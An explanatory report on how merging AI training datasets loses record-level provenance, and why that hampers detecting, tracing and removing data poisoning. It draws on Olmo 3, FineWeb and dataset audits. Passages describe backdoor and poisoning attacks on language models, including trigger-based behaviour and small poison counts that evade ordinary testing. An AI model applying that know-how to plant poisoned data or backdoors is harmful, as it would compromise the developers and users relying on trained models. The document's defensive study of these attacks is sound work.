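# Loss of provenance in merged training datasets and undetected data poisoning

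## What provenance, merged datasets and data poisoning are

Data provenance is information about where a piece of data came from, who supplied it and what has happened to it since. Developers of artificial intelligence usually train a model on a merged dataset, which combines data from many suppliers, and they often lose the information on who supplied which item when they merge the data. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately adds or changes training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If nobody can say where an item came from, an attacker may find it easier to plant harmful data that stays undiscovered or that nobody can remove afterwards.

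### How models learn, and from what

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values using records, which are individual items of data such as a document, an image with its label, or a question with its answer. A program feeds the records to the model, compares its output with what they contain, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After many adjustments, the model reproduces whatever patterns recur in the records, including unwanted ones.

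The shifts do not show which record caused them. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, points out that a model's parameters do not link back to the training data by default. Anyone who wants to know later where a record came from therefore has to keep that information with the data.

Large language models are trained in stages. Pretraining uses very large amounts of general text. Post-training then uses much smaller datasets to shape behaviour, such as how the model answers questions or when it refuses. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published all of the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material and a stage that extended the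 model to longer documents. Post-training used worked answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for the model to practise on.

Every stage draws on many sources. A source is one supplier of data, such as a website, a hospital, a contractor or an earlier dataset. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that trained other models on the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, lists the mix as 76.07% web pages, 13.57% scientific PDFs, 6.89% code, 2.56% mathematical web pages, 0.86% papers from the preprint site arXiv and 0.04% Wikipedia. The web pages alone come from an enormous number of separate websites. The midtraining mix has 24 components, and Ettinger and colleagues mark 20 of them as synthetic, meaning that they consist largely of text from other models. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that such text adds a second layer of uncertainty, since the model that wrote it may have been trained on undisclosed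 sources.

Developers mix data from many sources mainly because they need so much of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, so developers scrape data from a wide range of places. Post-training sets are small enough for one organisation to write, but developers often recruit many people or outside contractors to get more variety. Outside language models, cost is also a reason. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) notes that many organisations cannot afford to gather and label their own data, so they take it from external sources that they have no particular reason to trust. Conventional computer security tries to keep strangers out, whereas dataset creators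 "often invite the outside world in" (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*).

### Provenance and lineage

Lineage is the chain of datasets and processing steps that leads from the original sources to a given dataset. This chain can be long. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a given text was in a model's training data, describes the lineage of the web pages in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. A set of rules filtered a raw pool of crawled pages into a second dataset. Deduplication then removed identical or nearly identical records, and a quality classifier kept the top 10% of what was left. Only that 10% went into the merged dataset.

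Even careful documentation can leave a step in the data's history uncertain, as it does for the OLMo models, which are among the best documented in existence. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the arXiv papers in both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 come from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, which took them from an earlier dataset, RedPajama. *OLMo-Detect* also traces the OLMo 2 papers to RedPajama, but through Dolma 1.7 instead of Proof-Pile-2. Both accounts may be true if Dolma 1.7 took its copy from Proof-Pile-2.

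People can keep provenance at different levels of detail, and much of the later argument turns on the difference.

- Per dataset: a description of the merged dataset as a whole, such as a list of its components and their shares. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that went into an AI system, usually works at this level.
- Per source: a description of each supplier's contribution. Ettinger and colleagues do this when they report that their Wikipedia text ends in March 2023 and that they dropped every page of 25 words or fewer.
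- Per record: a source label, which is a field kept with each record that names the source or sources that supplied it.

Suppose ten hospitals pool their chest X-rays, and one of them later discovers that a technician mislabelled a month's worth of images. A list of the dataset's components shows that this hospital took part, and a description of its contribution may give the dates and the scanner. To remove only the affected images, the team needs a source label on every image. If an earlier processing step discarded those labels, the dataset has a provenance break, meaning a point in processing after which nobody can reliably trace a record to its source. A provenance break can go unnoticed even when the list of components is complete and accurate.

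### Data poisoning and its aims

In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and supplies the finished, compromised model. Provenance records for training data might help against data poisoning, since the harmful data must come from some source, but they are of little use against model poisoning.

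Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, and Vassilev and colleagues use much the same division. Some attackers want to make the model worse in general. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters in which the attacker fills spam with words from ordinary correspondence. A filter trained on those messages learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks real mail. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard measures such as accuracy usually reveal attacks of this kind, because the model gets visibly worse. The victim may still find out late.

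Other attackers want errors on a few chosen inputs. One attack in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues makes a speech recogniser misrecognise a particular digit when a particular person says it. Average accuracy over thousands of speakers would hardly change.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. In the classic demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a network for reading US street signs mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a special sticker. The attacker supplies records that pair the trigger with the wrong answer, and the model learns this association through the ordinary learning procedure, as it would any other regularity. Triggers can be inconspicuous. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists imperceptible image patterns, single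 tokens, whole sentences and writing styles among those that researchers have used.

### A harmless backdoor, and why tests miss it

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor. They took an openly available language model halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on a mixture of clean and poisoned records. The poisoned records taught the model to switch from English to German whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

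The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, here the percentage of texts with the trigger that the model continued in German. It was close to 100%. Clean accuracy is the percentage of texts without the trigger on which the model did not switch to German. The researchers also measured how often the model correctly ignored strings that resemble the trigger. An attacker wants all three figures to be high, and the backdoor did not reduce the last two.

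Those figures show how a backdoored model passes ordinary tests. If a developer gives this model a thousand normal English prompts, it continues them all in normal English, because none contains the trigger. More prompts of the same sort would not reveal the backdoor. A tester who suspected a backdoor and guessed at triggers would learn nothing from a guess that was close but wrong. The street-sign network behaved in the same way and performed at the state of the art on the user's own validation images. In that case, though, the imagined attacker trained the whole network for the customer and so had more control than someone who only contributes records. Good scores on such tests are no evidence of clean data, but a developer may still find a backdoor by examining the training data or the model's internals.

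The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. With *p* poisoned and *c* clean records it equals *p* / (*p* + *c*), so it falls as the clean data grows, even if the attacker does the same work. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that produces gibberish, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attack can therefore work at a very low poisoning rate, and the rate is a poor measure of the attacker's effort unless the number of poisoned records is also given.

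### Three claims

Discussions of provenance and poisoning often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Merging datasets loses information about the origin of records.
2. Poison can enter a merged dataset through a single source.
3. The loss of origin information makes poison harder to detect or undo.

Datasets can lose provenance labels through bookkeeping failures, without any attacker, and one can establish the loss by counting the records without labels. Poison can enter through a single source even when the bookkeeping is sound. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines attackers who inject content into third-party web pages and wait for crawlers to collect it. Each resulting record could have an accurate label for its source page and still contain the poison.

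Strong evidence for the first two claims does not establish the third, because the third is a comparison. Testing it properly would require giving two developers the same poisoned data, giving only one of them the source labels, and measuring how much of the poison each finds or removes. The labels might matter a great deal, or they might matter very little, either because the developer can spot the poison from its content alone or because the label is too coarse, as when it names a forum with a million users of whom one is hostile.

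### What provenance could be used for

Origin information might help against poisoning at three points, and each makes its own demands on the records.

The earliest defense is to refuse data at entry. Before merging a dataset, a developer can check who supplied it and whether it has changed since the supplier released it. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and put malicious content there. They recommend using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. The publisher posts the hashes, and the downloader recomputes and compares them. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with other US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, adds that buyers should consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free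 of known compromised material. Comparing hashes does not detect poison that was already in the file when the publisher computed the hash, and a supplier can certify only what it knows.

Once the data has arrived, reviewers can look for poisoning by comparing sources. If 1,000 records in a merged dataset of ten million are poisoned, they make up 0.01% of the whole, and a random sample of a few hundred records will probably contain none of them. If all 1,000 came from one contractor who supplied 20,000 records, they make up 5% of that contractor's work, and a random sample of a few hundred of the contractor's records will almost certainly include several. A reviewer still has to recognise them as odd, perhaps by comparing them with what other contractors wrote on the same subject. Comparing sources this way requires source labels, or at least separate files for each supplier. It also loses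 most of its advantage if an attacker spreads the poison thinly over many suppliers.

The remaining use of provenance is to withdraw a bad source after someone has discovered the problem. The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only log of changes to the data, partly because it "helps identify sources of maliciously modified data". If the records are labeled by source, deleting a source from the dataset is simple, but removing its effect from a model that has already trained on it is much harder. This removal is called machine unlearning, and Vassilev and colleagues describe two forms of it. Exact methods retrain the model from scratch or from a saved checkpoint, while approximate methods adjust the parameters to cancel the unwanted influence and give weaker guarantees. For poisoned pretraining data, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* notes that a remedy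 may require retraining from scratch.

Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or some $2.75 million at rental rates. Pretraining and the other early stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. A developer who can show that the bad source entered only in post-training has to repeat at most those nine days. Otherwise, the developer may have to repeat all 56, and without source labels would not know which records to leave out.

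## How merging removes the record of where data came from

A developer can remove a bad source only if the labels identifying it survive every step between collection and training, and often they do not. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in the talk *Data Provenance*, observed that information about origin is "typically lost" when people copy, transcribe or transform a database. Assembling a training set usually involves all three, and each step loses different information.

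### What arrives with each kind of data

The record of where data came from depends on how the data was collected. A web crawler stores the address of each page and the time of the visit. Crowdsourced labels usually come with a worker number, a timestamp and, if the organiser was careful, the version of the instructions the worker saw. A hospital scanner writes its model and settings into the image file. Purchased data may come with little more than a contract covering the whole delivery. For model-generated text, the useful facts are the model, the prompt and the documents included in the prompt.

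All of these help to establish who or what produced a record, yet no single set of columns suits them, since a scanner image has no web address and a web page has no calibration date. The same problem arises within text alone. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text from 30 sources, among them patents, parliamentary debates, chat logs and video transcripts. The natural identifier is a patent number for the patents and a channel for the video transcripts.

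### Putting everything into one format and one list

Before combining datasets, a developer maps them to a common format. The simplest way is to keep only the fields that all the datasets share, which can leave few fields. For example, the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists five fields for the first version of Dolma, a text corpus from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2): the text, an identifier, the source, and two fields called `created` and `added`.

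Users can still trace records to the originals with those fields, but the method differs by source. Ai2 (2023) explains in its datasheet that users can match the identifiers of web pages against the archive files of Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots. For C4, an older web dataset inside Dolma, they need the page addresses, and for the scientific papers, they look up the identifier in another corpus, S2ORC. Someone who drops the `source` column as redundant can no longer trace many records, even though every identifier is intact, because nobody can tell which archive to search.

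A developer can avoid some of this loss by packing the leftover fields into one block of text. The web corpus *Ultra FineWeb L1* does this with the page address, the archive record number and the crawl date. This keeps the fields, but every later program has to unpack the block to use them, and a program that copies only the text column loses them all. A developer can also leave a shared field empty when the sources have no comparable values for it. Placeholder Labs did this when it merged academic texts from the Common Pile and Dolma 3 (the pretraining data of Olmo 3) into a pool of 41 million documents. The common quality field is null throughout, and each source's own scores are kept alongside it as evidence about that source only.

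FineWeb, a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens, has more detailed labels because all its records come from Common Crawl. Each record has an identifier, the page address, the crawl date, the snapshot and the path of the archive file. The web pages in Dolma 3 have similar fields. Its scientific PDFs also have addresses, but under a different field name and with different processing notes. A program written for the web layout can stop with an error when it reaches the PDF records, and the quickest fix is to delete the columns that do not match.

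Concatenation, which joins the mapped files into one long list, changes no record, but it can lose the source if that is written only in the name of the file or folder. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* has folders named after the source and topic, such as science and technology pages from Common Crawl. If a user loads all the folders and shuffles the records without copying the folder name into each one, that label is lost. Outside researchers have built a table, *Dolma3*, that lists the file path, source family and web domain of every document. Such a table is easy to make while the folders still exist but may be impossible to make from a shuffled copy.

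### Removing duplicates

Deduplication reduces many copies of a text, each with its own label, to one copy with one label. In Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact copies, which cut the number of web pages from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. This discarded nearly 26 billion records, each of a text found at a particular address on a particular date. They then removed near-identical pages, which left 9.8 billion.

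Deduplication keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates without checking which is the original. Dolma 3 keeps the most recently crawled page. FineWeb keeps one at random, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains. FineWeb also builds its groups by chaining, so if documents A and B each resemble C, all three go into one group even if A and B do not match each other. The source label that survives may therefore belong to a document that the program never judged similar to the one it discarded.

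The Common Pile's program treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. It checks this with a Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether a sequence has probably appeared before but doesn't store the sequence or its origin. Nobody can therefore use the filter to find out which earlier document a dropped document matched.

Some corpora keep some information about the missing copies. Web records in Dolma 3 have a field for the number of exact duplicates, and records that belonged to a near-duplicate group also have the group's ID and size. These counts give some indication of how widely a text had spread, but they don't identify who published the other copies, so a user can't use them to find everything that a particular website supplied.

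A document's identifier may not show where the document came from. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) computes each identifier from the document's text, so two websites that publish the same words get the same identifier. This makes copies easy to find, but the identifier can't be used to tell their suppliers apart. FineWeb's identifiers, by contrast, come from Common Crawl and point to one particular capture of a page.

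The number of labels that survive also depends on how widely a developer searches for duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all 96 snapshots together, which left 4 trillion tokens and removed as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots. Models trained on the result improved very little. In one old snapshot, the 10% that survived was worse than the 90% removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately and kept 20 trillion tokens. They did this to improve model quality, but it also lets a page captured in several snapshots keep several records, each with its own date and address.

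### Filtering and cleaning

Filters remove whole records and leave the labels on the others untouched, but they also discard information about the source as a whole. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues did much of their filtering before deduplication, using blocklists of web addresses and rules about length, repetition, symbols and language to reduce 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. If 95% of a site's pages fail a spam test, the remaining 5% probably deserve suspicion, but they look like any other pages unless someone has kept a tally of rejections by source.

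Cleaning removes clues to origin from the text of the records. Kandpal and colleagues delete licence statements, document preambles and other boilerplate, and replace email addresses with placeholders. Ettinger and colleagues strip web addresses from the text of their PDFs. Programs that extract text from web pages aim to discard menus and boilerplate, and much of the ownership information is at the edges of the page. In the talk *Building Public Data for LLMs*, Biderman, the director of the research group EleutherAI, notes that websites typically display their licences in sidebars and footers.

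This cleaning is reasonable, since a model gains little from training on the same copyright notice a million times. But it leaves the metadata as the only evidence of origin. A Common Pile dataset of medical articles sensibly records each document's licence in a separate metadata field, according to its dataset card. If that field is wrong, the notice that could have exposed the error may no longer be in the text.

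### When a model rewrites the text

Models now convert much training data from one form to another. Ai2 used a model to transcribe the PDFs in Dolma 3, and Kandpal and colleagues used one to transcribe more than 1.1 million videos. Each transcript has one source, so a program can copy the source's label to it. The program should also record the transcription, because an error might come from the model rather than the author. Dolma 3's PDF records do this fairly well, with fields for the version of the transcription program and the number of pages that a simpler tool handled because that program failed.

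Paraphrasing, summarising and translation make the source even harder to trace. A paraphrase shares few long word sequences with its source page, and a translation shares almost none, so a search for matching text will probably miss the source. Deduplication will also treat two paraphrases of one page as two independent records. If the developer did not store the identifiers of the input pages when the model wrote the output, there may be no reliable way to recover them. A question-and-answer pair based on several pages needs several identifiers, which a single source field cannot hold.

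Kandpal and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding all text generated by language models, although their reason is legal. Nobody has yet established whether a developer may put an open licence on text from a model trained on unlicensed data. Few developers exclude model-generated text. For example, Olmo 3's midtraining data is largely synthetic.

### Resampling and release

Developers rarely train on the merged pool in its natural proportions. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures, used their scores to predict which mixture would work best, and then sampled the pool to match that mixture. Mathematical web pages went from 21.4 million documents in the pool to 95.5 million in the training mix, so each appears about four and a half times on average. Pages from the general web fell from 9.67 billion to 3.15 billion. Kandpal and colleagues repeated some small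 sources six times in a training run of one trillion tokens.

Resampling need not destroy source labels, since each copy can keep its label. But it makes a description of the pool a poor guide to the data used in training. A source's share of the pool may be several times smaller or larger than its share of the training data, and anyone investigating a suspicious source needs to know its share of the training data. Even the published training mix may be approximate. Ettinger and colleagues describe theirs as a reconstruction of the data they sampled during training.

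The dataset is then released under a new name, and other people build on it. *Dolma 3 Pool* contains only the web pages and PDFs, and links to earlier datasets for everything else. Its link for the arXiv papers goes to RedPajama, so a reader of the dataset page would not know that the papers also passed through Proof-Pile-2, where someone could have changed them.

Users can also end up with different data under the same name. The Dolma 3 web files mark certain passages as repeated text to be removed, but *SwaFlow* reports that the files do not specify how to apply the marks. Its researchers left the passages in. Two groups could therefore both report training on this dataset but have used different versions of 14.3% of its documents, although the marks affect only 1.63% of the text.

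### What a complete label would contain

A complete record of origin needs two kinds of provenance, which Buneman and his colleagues distinguished for databases in *Why and Where* (2001). Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists, and where-provenance is the place from which the program copied a particular value.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives the example of a travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. The agency HarborCruz appears in the answer because of one row in each table, so both rows belong to its why-provenance. The where-provenance of its phone number, meaning the place the number was copied from, is the agency table alone. The agency's name is in both tables, and the programmer may copy it from either. This choice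 changes the name's where-provenance but not the answer. Similarly, two merging programs can produce identical text with different source labels.

When a model paraphrases a page, the paraphrase has little where-provenance, because the model copied few of the words. Its why-provenance is still the original page, together with the model and the prompt.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turned provenance into arithmetic. Each record carries a tag, and the operations that combine records also combine their tags:

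- Union: if two datasets *R*₁ and *R*₂ both contain record *t*, its new tag is *R*₁(*t*) + *R*₂(*t*).
- Join: if a program builds a record from *t*₁ in one dataset and *t*₂ in the other, the new tag is *R*₁(*t*₁) · *R*₂(*t*₂).
- Selection: a filter multiplies the tag by 1 if the record passes and by 0 if it fails.

A tag of 0 means that the record is absent, so addition represents alternatives, any one of which is enough, and multiplication represents ingredients that are all necessary. Green and colleagues prove that a standard list of laws for rearranging database queries holds exactly when the tags form a commutative semiring. In a commutative semiring, addition and multiplication behave as they do for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on: order and grouping do not matter, multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times 0 is 0. Subtraction is not required. If every input record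 starts with its own letter as a tag, each result's tag is a polynomial in those letters.

Suppose two suppliers, B and D, contribute to a medical dataset, and the letters *b* and *d* stand for everything each sends. Both send the same page on treating burns, so its tag is *b* + *d*. B also sends a photograph of a rash and D sends a diagnosis for it, and the merging program joins them into one labelled image with the tag *b*·*d*.

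Now the developer stops trusting D and sets *d* to 0. B also supplied the page, so the page's tag becomes *b* + 0 = *b* and it stays in the dataset. The image depends on D's diagnosis, so its tag becomes *b* · 0 = 0 and it is removed.

A theorem in the same paper justifies this shortcut. It covers any sequence of unions, joins, selections and projections (a projection keeps only some columns and adds the tags of rows that become identical). Running such a sequence with letters as tags and then replacing the letters with values gives the same result as replacing the letters first. Setting *d* to 0 in the finished dataset therefore has the same effect as repeating the whole merge without D.

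A plain list of contributors would not show which results survive the loss of a source. The page and the image would both have the list {B, D}, but only one of them survives the loss of D. Green and colleagues give an example of two results that depend on the same inputs, *r* and *s*, and have the polynomials 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If *s* is untrustworthy and is set to 0, the first result remains because its polynomial still contains 2*r*², while the second is removed because its polynomial becomes 0.

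Buneman and his colleagues had already proposed recording a set of "witnesses", each a group of inputs that is enough to produce the result, which gives more detail than a plain list. The page has the witnesses {B} and {D}, and the image has the single witness {B, D}. These witnesses are enough to determine what must be removed when a source is withdrawn. The polynomials also record the number of copies. When *b* and *d* both equal 1, the page's tag equals 2, the number of copies before deduplication. A developer who resamples the data needs these counts.

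A developer might instead start with a bad record and ask which sources to remove. *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) studies how to do this while changing as few other results as possible. The developer must delete the burns page from both suppliers' data to remove it. Deleting either the photograph or the diagnosis is enough to remove the image, and the better choice depends on what else was built from each.

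### One copy with one label

Ordinary deduplication stores much less than this. It keeps one copy of the burns page with the label of whichever supplier the program happened to choose. The labelled image has a similar problem if the format has only one source field. The table shows what happens when the developer withdraws D by deleting every record labelled D.

| Record | Full tag | Correct result without D | Stored label | Result of deleting by label |
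|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns page | *b* + *d* | stays | B | stays (correct) |
| Burns page | *b* + *d* | stays | D | deleted (wrong) |
| Labelled image | *b*·*d* | deleted | B | stays (wrong) |
| Labelled image | *b*·*d* | deleted | D | deleted (correct) |

Deleting a good page by mistake wastes data, but keeping an image with an untrustworthy diagnosis is worse, because the developer now believes that D's influence is gone. The burns page labelled B also carries some risk, because if D turns out to be hostile, reviewers will want to read everything D sent, and a search for the label D will miss this page.

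Even the full tag can be wrong, because the sum *b* + *d* assumes that B and D obtained the page independently. If B had copied it from D's website, both copies would depend on D and the tag should be *d* + *d*, which becomes 0 when D is withdrawn. Penedo and colleagues point out that the web is full of mirrors, aggregators and templated pages. A developer who sees the same text from two suppliers may take it as confirmation when both copies have the same origin.

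Near-duplicates are harder to handle because the copies differ. Suppose D's version of the burns page gives a different dose of a painkiller, and the program keeps the newest version, as it does in Dolma 3. If D's version is newer, it replaces B's in the dataset. Deleting D's records later leaves no page on burns, whereas a merge without D would have kept B's version. The arithmetic of Green and colleagues does not cover this case, since the presence of one record now causes the absence of another. Later work added a kind of subtraction called monus to cover it, and *ProvSQL* (2025) describes a provenance-tracking database system that uses this operation. In its true-or-false form, B's version would have the tag "*b* and not *d*", which becomes true again when *d* becomes false. The developer can then restore B's version, but only if someone has kept its text.

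### Missing, wrong and coarse labels

A developer trying to remove a source can at least see when a label is missing. In one row of Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, a re-uploaded copy of an educational selection from FineWeb, the date field is null. The row still has the page address and archive path, and the path includes the year and number of the crawl, so a user can recover an approximate date. If nothing else survives, the developer has to decide whether to keep or delete all the unlabelled records, but can at least count them to see how much data the decision affects.

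A wrong source label is harder to notice than a missing one. The clearest examples involve licences, which are passed from dataset to dataset just as source names are. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a work under a licence that its owner never gave. Biderman cites a copy of the discussion site Hacker News on the data platform Kaggle. An account named after Y Combinator, the company that runs Hacker News, had posted the copy with open licences, although the site prohibits commercial use. The company could not confirm that it had authorised the upload. Biderman's team also found full television episodes on YouTube that users had marked as openly licensed. She thinks such relabelling is often innocent and sometimes malicious. An attacker who re-uploads altered data can also enter a false source.

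Automatic checks do not catch enough of these errors. Kandpal and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages with an open-licence marker and found many on which the licence covered only a picture. They then checked the thousand largest domains by hand and kept those where everything was openly licensed. For YouTube, they chose over 2,000 channels that publish original material. This improves the labels considerably but leaves out any source that nobody has time to check.

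A label can also be accurate but too coarse to use. The dataset *fineweb 10k* has two source columns, but in the displayed rows they contain only FineWeb's name and its location on Hugging Face. Biderman mentions a dataset that gives the licence of some documents as "various open data". In the arithmetic above, a coarse label replaces *b* and *d* with the single letter *c*. The burns page then has the tag *c* + *c* and the image has *c*·*c*. Setting *c* to 0 deletes both, along with everything else from either supplier, so the developer can't remove D without also removing B.

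## How much of that record is missing in public AI datasets

A developer who builds on public data starts with whatever labels earlier builders kept. The large audits of public data measure whether a dataset's page shows the right licence, whether a model's page names its training datasets, and whether a dataset's documentation names the datasets it came from. They do not count how many individual records still have a usable source label. Their results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from where the researchers looked.

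### Licences as a stand-in for origin

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a volunteer research collective of the same name, examined licensing for 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular post-training collections. Annotators looked for the licence that each dataset's creators had given it, then compared it with what the hosting sites displayed. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, showed no licence for 69% of the datasets, and the code-sharing site GitHub showed none for 72%. Of the 1,289 datasets without a licence on Hugging Face, the annotators found one for 894 by searching papers and repositories.

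In their audit, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues report that 66% of the Hugging Face licences fell into a different category of permitted use from the one the annotators assigned, but most of these mismatches are missing labels. Among the 569 datasets for which Hugging Face displayed a licence, the label was wrong for 309, or 54%. In 175 of those cases, the annotators could find no licence from the creators. A common cause was that someone had applied the licence for a repository's code to the data.

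A dataset can have no licence and still give the web address of every page in it, or have a correct licence and no source labels. For someone worried about poisoning, these rates therefore mainly show how badly people copy even one short field from site to site. The audit has less evidence on origin. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues write that after several rounds of repackaging the original sources are "often lost or not well known". Volunteers went through about 500 papers to recover them, and still had to list the source of 7.0% of the datasets as undisclosed web pages.

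A second audit from the same initiative extended the work to 3,916 datasets. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, found no licence or statement of intended use for 19% of the text datasets, 14% of the speech datasets and 36% of the video datasets. (Such omissions also extend to code and models: Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found no declared licence for 35.4% of the repositories, models and datasets they collected.)

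The second audit also compared each dataset's licence with the terms of its sources. For 79% of the text, measured in tokens, the dataset had a permissive licence or no licence, even though at least one source restricted commercial use. The same was true of 55% of speech and 65% of video, measured in hours. Longpre, Singh and colleagues attribute this to datasets being repeatedly repackaged without their documentation. This is closer to the poisoning problem than a blank licence field is, because information about the source was lost before it reached the user.

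For model-generated text, the model is part of the origin. They found that the most common entry among the synthetic text datasets was ChatGPT with no version given, at 15.0%. If one version of ChatGPT were found to be compromised, a developer could not tell from the documentation which of those datasets to withdraw.

### What the hosting site records

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, looked for links between datasets. They collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, of which only 308 named their datasets directly. To find more, they had a language model read the descriptions of the applications and the models behind them, and people checked its answers. This identified 2,406 datasets, and the researchers could link only 68 of them (2.8%) to another dataset.

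Some of the other 2,338 datasets may also have been made from earlier ones. Ma and colleagues counted only datasets that were subsets of another or belonged to a collection, and they attribute the low number mainly to poor documentation. The contrast with models supports this explanation. Model pages on Hugging Face usually state whether a model was adapted from an earlier one, and the researchers used those statements to find a parent for 42.8% of the models that the applications used directly.

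The link from a model to its training data is also usually missing. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 136,890 (7.1%) had a tag naming a training dataset. In a smaller group of models, the researchers could not match 2,321 of the 12,514 distinct dataset names to a dataset on the site.

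Jewitt and colleagues then checked 3,338 datasets that they could trace through a model to a working application. Of these, 34.7% had no README, the file where people normally describe what a dataset contains and how they made it. They do not extend their results for these chains to the rest of the site. A dataset could enter this group only if a model named it, and such datasets may be better documented than others.

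Even when a dataset had a proper copyright notice, the models trained on it often left the notice out. The researchers checked models trained on the few datasets that had both a full licence text and a copyright notice naming the owner, and found the same notice in 16 of 58 cases.

The 7.1% figure is harsh because most uploads are obscure. Only 7.7% of the models had received even one "like" from a user. Among those models and their ancestors, about 26% could be traced to a dataset, either directly or through an ancestor.

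In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine 2,875 of the most downloaded models. In 2025, about 39% of downloads went to models whose training data was both disclosed and available, down from 79.3% in 2022 and earlier. For adapted models, the annotators considered only the data added during adaptation, so some of that 39% may have gone to models built on base models whose data nobody outside the developer has seen. Popular models are better documented than the average upload, but that advantage has shrunk quickly. An AI bill of materials generated from these models' pages would have the same gaps.

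### Rebuilding lineage from papers and web pages

A paper or blog post may describe a dataset's parents even when the hosting site has no record of them. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover lineage from such documents. They started with 83 widely used post-training datasets in mathematics, code, science and general conversation, and searched using a group of agents, language models that can look things up and pass results to one another.

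For each dataset, the agents worked through these steps:

1. Check that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and work out its release date, using the earlier of the upload date and the date of its paper.
2. Read the README, find the papers, code repositories and blog posts that it mentions, and fetch them.
3. Extract every dataset that the builders actually used, leaving out those they mentioned only for comparison or testing. For each one, note how they used it, the supporting passage and a level of confidence.
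4. Merge the results, match informal names to Hugging Face identifiers, and discard any "source" released after the dataset it supposedly fed.
5. Add each newly found source to the queue and start again.

The search along a branch stopped when a dataset had no identifiable source or dated from before 2020. People reviewed the links that the agents had little confidence in. The 83 starting datasets led to 430 datasets joined by 971 links.

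The difference from Ma and colleagues' 68 links is partly due to selection, since Li and colleagues chose prominent datasets, which tend to have papers. But the method also matters. Both studies include Tulu 3, a family of post-training datasets from Ai2. Ma and colleagues found a collection with 32 members and nothing further upstream, and they concluded from their links that no dataset had evolved more than once. In Li and colleagues' graph, the main Tulu 3 training mixture has 18 direct sources and an ancestry eight levels deep. This information was public but scattered across documents that someone assembling a training set would probably not have time to read.

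The graph also shows how much reuse there is. Mathematics datasets are on average 2.92 levels deep, compared with 1.05 for general ones. MATH, a collection of competition problems, feeds 19 other datasets directly, and GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, feeds 14. A bad record in either could spread to many other datasets.

The agents may invent links in the graph, and Li and colleagues do not report how often the finished graph is wrong. When a README says only that a dataset is "based on" another, the agents either guess how its builders used the source or record a direct copy by default. The links also connect whole datasets, so they do not show which source each record came from.

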